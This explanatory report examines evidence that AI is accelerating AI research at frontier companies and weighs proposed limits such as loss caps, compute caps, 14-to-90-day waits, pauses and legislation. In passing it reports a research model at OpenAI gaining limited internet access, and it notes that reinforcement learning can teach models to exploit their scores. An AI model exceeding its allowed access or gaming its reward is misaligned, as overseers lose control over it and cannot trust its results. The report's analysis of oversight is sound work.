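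This estimate is weak because it assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI tends to write longer code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a comparable task. If the central figure of 1.83 applies to Anthropic, the real increase there would be about 4.4-fold. Kwa also expects AI to help less with the most important code. Both adjustments together lower the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code simply because it has become easy or fun, which would lower the figure further.

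The assumption that AI helps only with code lowers the estimated uplift. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22. Kwa's overall estimate for the second quarter of 2026 is about 2.5, which seems reasonable, though it is a personal view that others at METR dispute.

*When AI builds itself* also reports Claude's results on particular research tasks, which indicate its ability but can't be used to calculate the pace of AI development. In one task, Claude has to make the training code for a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold. Anthropic says these figures don't represent speed-ups in real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

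Mythos Preview chose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, but this was at 129 moments Anthropic had picked in which the researcher was about to take a detour. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both comparisons. The rise in scores from one model to the next is good evidence of improvement, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than the people it works with.

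### Asking the staff

Surveys give the largest estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. An earlier survey of the heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 found a median multiple of 2 and a mean above 3. Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, suspected that those numbers were inflated, according to a post wunan shared on LessWrong. By October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the average at about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

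There are good reasons to discount such answers. Respondents have to imagine how their recent work would have gone without AI, which gets harder the longer they have relied on it. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI tools than Anthropic's staff have now, so Anthropic's staff may not make the same error, but the trial shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

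The wording of the question also matters. METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced in its own survey of AI users. Someone who builds an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day has worked far faster, but the gain in value is small if they would never have spent a day on it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called on Anthropic to publish the exact question behind its figure of 4 and how long people had spent answering. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

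The change over time is more informative than any single answer. If staff always exaggerated by the same factor, a rise from 2 to 12 within about a year would still mean that uplift had grown sixfold. But Anthropic surveyed different groups in different ways, and enthusiasts are probably more likely to vote in an emoji poll. The surveys are therefore evidence that uplift increased a lot, but they don't establish by how much.

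### The trial that developers avoided

A randomised trial should remove most of these biases. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) judged the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

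For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't speed up the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds four of the sped-up tasks from the trial, the remaining six take 60 hours by hand and 52 with AI, so the trial shows a saving of only 13%.

METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made the problem worse. Developers' time was also harder to record because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

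The second trial is weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they valued it, but they may have valued it for making work more pleasant rather than faster. The trial also covered open-source projects, which differ from frontier laboratories, and used models from 2025, so it can't rule out an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2026.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

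OpenAI's reports mostly describe how much work the company gives to AI. *Research acceleration* presents OpenAI's automated "research intern" as progress toward RSI, and the company had already reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and the size of the increase reflects that low starting point more than the pace of research. The rise is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find agents useful, but a company could run 100 times as many agents and improve its models only slightly faster. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can do research, and no outside team has published an assessment of OpenAI's pace comparable to METR's study of Anthropic.

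Google DeepMind's account is the strongest evidence against a general acceleration. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

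This shows that having AI write most of the code is not enough to produce a visible acceleration. It doesn't refute METR's finding, since the two companies could be moving at different speeds. Google DeepMind's result is also limited because it comes from the company itself, and because a steady trend can hide a recent change when only one or two models are new enough to show it.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The pace may have changed since the October report, or he may have meant only that AI now helps with a lot of the work. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index. An updated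 index from Google DeepMind would show whether the trend had changed.

### Whether the estimates fit together

The different kinds of evidence can be compared using the earlier formula, in which progress in methods rises with research labour to the power of 0.55 if research compute stays the same. Combined with Genewein and colleagues' figures for methods, chips and spending, the formula converts each estimate of researcher uplift into an estimate of overall acceleration.

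| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Implied overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from code merged in the second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.3 |

METR's main estimate from the index is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for an acceleration of about 1.7, which by the same formula requires an uplift of between 5 and 6. That uplift is higher than Kwa's estimate, but it refers to later and better models. It is about half of what staff reported in October, but staff could easily have overstated the help they get by a factor of two, so the evidence from Anthropic is reasonably consistent.

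This confirmation is limited because the formula is itself an assumption and most of the numbers come from one company. The calculation also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would raise the uplift needed. But verbose code inflates Kwa's estimate, optimism inflates the survey results, and neither affects the index. If there were no substantial speed-up, several separate errors would be needed for all of them to suggest one.

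Together, the measurements make it likely that AI has considerably increased the output of Anthropic's researchers and that the company's models are improving faster than before October 2025. A doubled pace is a sensible central estimate, but the change could be much smaller. AI is probably an important cause of the faster improvement, and METR may well be right that it is the main one, but the public evidence alone doesn't establish this. Nothing published so far shows a similar acceleration across the whole industry.

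### Telling a one-off gain from a compounding one

Even if an acceleration came entirely from AI, it could happen only once. Coding agents may have removed a single large obstacle, after which research continues at a faster but steady pace. Cotra's extrapolation requires the pace to keep rising.

Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. The table shows how many more points it would gain in three cases.

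| What happens next | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace falls back to its old rate | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| The pace stays doubled | 8 | 15 | 30 |
| The pace doubles again every six months | 9 | 22 | 65 |

After three months, a steady doubled pace and a compounding one differ by only a point or two. A single strong model could easily hide that difference, since Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points higher than Opus 4.6. The gap is about seven points after six months and unmistakable after a year. According to Brinsa, METR's data on newer internal models are already evidence against a temporary jump. The data don't yet show whether the faster pace is steady or compounding.

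The index will be a good guide only if it includes tasks that the newest models still fail. It also needs to include internal models, dated from when staff began to use them. Otherwise a company's AI development could speed up for months before outsiders had anything to measure.

A rising curve wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because more chips could also produce one. To isolate AI's contribution, a company could repeat METR's experiment on a fixed research task with every new model. In the pilot, researchers with a newer Claude model worked 1.8 times as fast as those with an older one. Uplift would be compounding if later models brought similar gains over their predecessors, and levelling off if the ratio fell towards 1, even if benchmark scores kept rising.

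That experiment would show whether AI was speeding up researchers' work. To tell whether the faster work was also producing better AI, an auditor would need quarterly figures for research labour, research compute and the compute multipliers the company had found. If labour kept rising steeply while the yield of new multipliers stayed flat, scarce compute or harder problems would be offsetting the gains in labour. If the yield also rose, by more than the growth in research compute could explain, the feedback loop would be strengthening.

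Anthropic has at least some of these figures, since METR saw data on training compute and staff numbers, as well as estimates of progress in methods. Those estimates are among the redacted material. Toner and colleagues found that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and that the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on these indicators.

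## Whether the acceleration can be limited

Limiting AI development is a separate problem from auditing it, although poor access to a company's records makes both harder. An auditor can establish that a company has doubled its pace without being able to slow it down, and a regulator could ration chips without understanding the research that runs on them. To limit development, somebody has to choose what to limit and set a threshold, notice in time when a company reaches it, and have the power to make the company stop. Anthropic has already set itself such a threshold and passed it.

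### How Anthropic passed its own threshold

The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubled pace, but its wording leaves a lot to judgement. As Cotra summarises it, the baseline is the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, so an unusually slow year can't be used. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, which lets it act before the evidence is complete. AI only has to be a plausible cause, so the threshold can apply even if AI's exact share of the acceleration is uncertain.

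In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research as very low. METR agreed with that conclusion in its May review, but wrote that the report's own evidence would probably have led it to disagree. It was persuaded by evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. For anyone designing a limit, METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully.

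In August, Anthropic's next report rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds the company noticeably less confident in this assessment than in the previous one, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", although the private estimate was only just below two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

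At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

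If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. At a doubled pace, that time would have produced nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. Crossing the threshold doesn't bind Anthropic to stop training, because in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a public statement against Anthropic cite that decision, as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

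### Why a speed limit is noticed late

Part of this delay would have occurred even if the company had published everything. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year, and a gap of less than six points could be chance. If the pace doubles, the index takes about five months to rise six points above the old trend. Distinguishing a doubled pace from a 1.7-fold increase takes 16 months. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, which the index would take more than 13 years to distinguish from a doubling. A company near the threshold could therefore claim for a long time that its pace had not yet doubled, and no one could prove it wrong.

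The delay matters more if the acceleration compounds. If the pace doubles every six months and people recognise each level five months late, a company will be moving at about 3.6 times its original pace when it learns that it has reached twice that pace. To act at 2, it would have to set its threshold at about 1.1, which is almost impossible to distinguish from no change on the index.

So a threshold based only on observed progress is likely to fail in the case it was designed for. Anthropic's policy sensibly addresses this by adding the words "or expect", but a forecast depends heavily on who makes it. Anthropic made this one, and it had a commercial interest in the result and held most of the evidence. More direct indicators would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well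 people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These figures can change before a new model has a score on the index.

### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI has proposed limiting capability instead of speed. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a pretrained network is about what comes next in a text. If the network gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, then

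perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose it gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is 1/128 and the perplexity is 3.4, so the network was about as unsure as someone choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. A better network has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss, which is the quantity that pretraining reduces. (Real models predict fragments of words, called tokens.)

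Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

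Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. So far, the plan consists of a proposed unit of measurement and a principle for using it.

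Loss is a useful unit for a limit because models can usually still get better at predicting text after benchmarks saturate. It is also available early, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore see that it was approaching a limit before it had a finished agent to put to work.

Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most importantly that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these examples, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

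| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, about a year's progress at Anthropic's old rate. Three Claude Sonnet models also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably more capable model.

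OpenAI's longer record counts just as much against the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A cap slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time, including its reasoning models. Loss has fallen sharply again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would constrain the company more now. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and the company acknowledges using little test text.

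Kaplan also argues that companies could change their loss without changing what their models can do, for example by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A company close to a cap would want its model to look worse at predicting text, and it could arrange that by leaving out training material that resembles the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. A limit that applied to every company would need a shared test, preferably on text that none of them had seen.

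Kaplan warns that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. The danger is plausible, since a model that learns from a score can also learn to exploit it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity has risen at 52% of the rate of the best scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. At Anthropic, that would roughly cancel the doubling. Ivanov says it is far from certain that the result applies to those companies, especially if a cap left them no other way to improve their models and they put all their effort into raising capability at a given perplexity.

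Kaplan would combine several measures, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A combined limit would be harder to get around than a cap on loss alone, but it would give companies more to dispute, because someone would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

### Counting compute

Compute is easier to measure than capability. Chips are physical, a few companies make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. The amount of computation in a training run follows from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on compute without access to a model's weights or the developer's research.

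A fixed cap on compute becomes less effective over time because better methods get more from the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that methods triple efficiency each year. At that rate, the cap would allow the equivalent of three times as much compute after one year and nine times after two. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

Faster research by AI makes a cap on training compute less effective. At the old pace, growth in training compute supplied about 55% of the yearly gain in effective compute (measured in logarithms), so freezing it would have removed more than half of the progress. If the pace has doubled entirely through better methods, the same freeze removes only 27%, and the cap would then have to shrink by about 97% a year to hold capability steady. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to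 compute alone because much of the acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

These figures refer to training runs. A cap on all of a company's compute, including what it uses for experiments and for running AI researchers, would also slow the search for better methods, so it would be the stronger limit. It still might not prevent an intelligence explosion, because the software loop could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips if r stayed above 1 and experiments didn't become the bottleneck.

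Compute thresholds in law can quickly become outdated. California's main law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account of the compute behind recent Claude models, some of the most capable models would fall outside that definition, although the law could still cover their developer because of a larger model it trained. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This lower threshold would keep covering the most capable models for longer as training methods improve, but not indefinitely.

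### A wait before each new model joins the research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters as cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

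The rule is simple to state, and anyone with access to a company's systems can check it fairly easily. People need to agree only on whether the model advances the frontier and when it was first used for research, not on how capable it is.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of RSI and a critical level of capability. Six such waits would total 84 days. The true delay would be shorter, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait. METR's pilot experiment gives a ratio of 1.8 between the research speeds with a new model and an old one. If that ratio held for all of a company's research, the old model would accomplish in 14 days what the new one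 could do in about eight, so the company would lose only about six days per wait.

| Length of the wait | Most trips round the loop in a year | Research time lost per generation | Lost over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 6 days | 5 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 27 days | 5 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 40 days | 8 months |

Häggström is right that a 14-day wait would barely slow development at today's pace. The second column is a better argument for the rule. A fixed wait sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, which rules out infinite growth in a finite time. The wait slows development only a little while new models appear every few months, but much more if they begin to appear every few weeks. In that respect it suits an intelligence explosion better than a cap on compute does.

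The wait would also give people time to examine a model before it could influence its successor. A wait of fourteen days would give them as long as METR had for its September assessment of Mythos 5.1. If correcting a serious fault takes about three months, only the longest proposed wait would be enough.

A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small updates to its own researchers and arguing that none advanced the frontier. It could also use the new model for research that it labeled as safety work but that improved capabilities. An evaluator working inside the company might notice either practice.

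### Pauses in practice

Companies showed in 2026 that they can stop some of their work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Altman and Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

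The halt system deals with the easiest part of the problem, which is stopping quickly once someone gives the order. Half a minute is fast enough for almost any emergency, but someone has to notice the emergency first, and the Hugging Face break-in in July reportedly went undiscovered for several days. Gradual acceleration is even harder to notice, because there may never be a single moment that looks like an emergency.

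Anthropic recently moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The decision didn't follow an incident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff also moved from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and related projects.

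In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length gives up about half of a three-month lead, which makes it better evidence of willingness to slow down than a promise would be.

However, reinforcement learning can continue on existing models while pretraining is delayed. Kaplan's objection to a cap on loss applies here too, because in his figures capability rises substantially with no change in pretraining. Moving staff out of reinforcement learning reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Anthropic's proposed figures on compute allocation would let outsiders see how much work on capabilities had stopped, particularly if independent evaluators checked them.

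Both companies also decided for themselves when to stop and resume. Anthropic's February decision shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the law requires

No law in California, New York or the European Union limits how fast a company may improve its models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closest to addressing self-improvement. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act mainly concerns models that a company places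 on the market, so it is less clear whether it applies to a model that only the company's own researchers use.

These rules could reveal a danger, but a company can comply with them while its pace doubles. They don't require companies to report the figures needed to detect an acceleration, such as the share of research that AI performs or the yearly gain from better methods. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on such figures. They also argue that governments must prepare any response in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. In Cotra's extrapolation, the pace would double three times in less than eleven months, which is less time than most legislatures take to pass a major law.

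Amodei's proposed federal law would go further. It would require risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'. Besides the wait before using new models for research, it would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two further features. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and complying with the law wouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness.

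Under voluntary limits, no agency has the power to block a training run. An agency with that power would still have to measure capability, which is difficult to do with loss or compute, and it would need enough expertise to overrule a company about the company's own model.

### Competitors who agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, so companies would prefer to slow down together, but agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce are often illegal. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had publicly supported slowing AI and that this amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that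 companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Under Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt limits on its own. This may be legally safer than a joint agreement, but the lawsuit challenges the kind of public statement that would encourage other companies to follow. A limit set by law would avoid this problem, because companies can all obey it without making an agreement with each other.

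Governments have begun to discuss common rules. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. These topics don't include a limit on the speed of AI development, but any enforceable limit would need independent checks and disclosure. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in a crisis without slowing either country down.

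### The case that limits would fail or cost too much

If more capable AI would bring many cures forward, each year of delay could lead to a very large number of deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay in which he first called for a slower pace, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm from delay would depend on what a limit covers. The wait Amodei proposes would still let existing models work on medicine, and would keep the new model only from research into more capable AI. A long freeze on capability would delay cures far more, since some may require models that don't yet exist.

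A limit could also replace several small jumps in AI progress with one large, sudden one. If a country banned large training runs for a year while its stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year and methods kept tripling in efficiency, the first run after the ban could use about ten times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Loosening the limit in steps, as Altman and Brockman suggest, would reduce this risk, and so would restricting research as well as the final runs.

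The hardest objection to answer is that limits would restrain only those who accept them. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China didn't slow down, the United States could delay for no longer than that without falling behind. With a 90-day wait, six generations would use up about eight months of the lead. Export controls on chips might lengthen it. Secret projects are also a problem, because a rival could hide its use of a model in research more easily than a data centre.

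Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the United States' lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than any such lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

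Amodei mentions international coordination in his November essay but gives it a much smaller role. He believes that careful choices can make the risks "very small", and seems to expect that a domestic slowdown could achieve most of this. He and Lifland disagree more about how long alignment will take than about how to build a limit. A modest legally required delay and a few voluntary ones might be enough if alignment needs only several more months of work, but any limit that one country could impose on itself would run out too soon if alignment needs many years.
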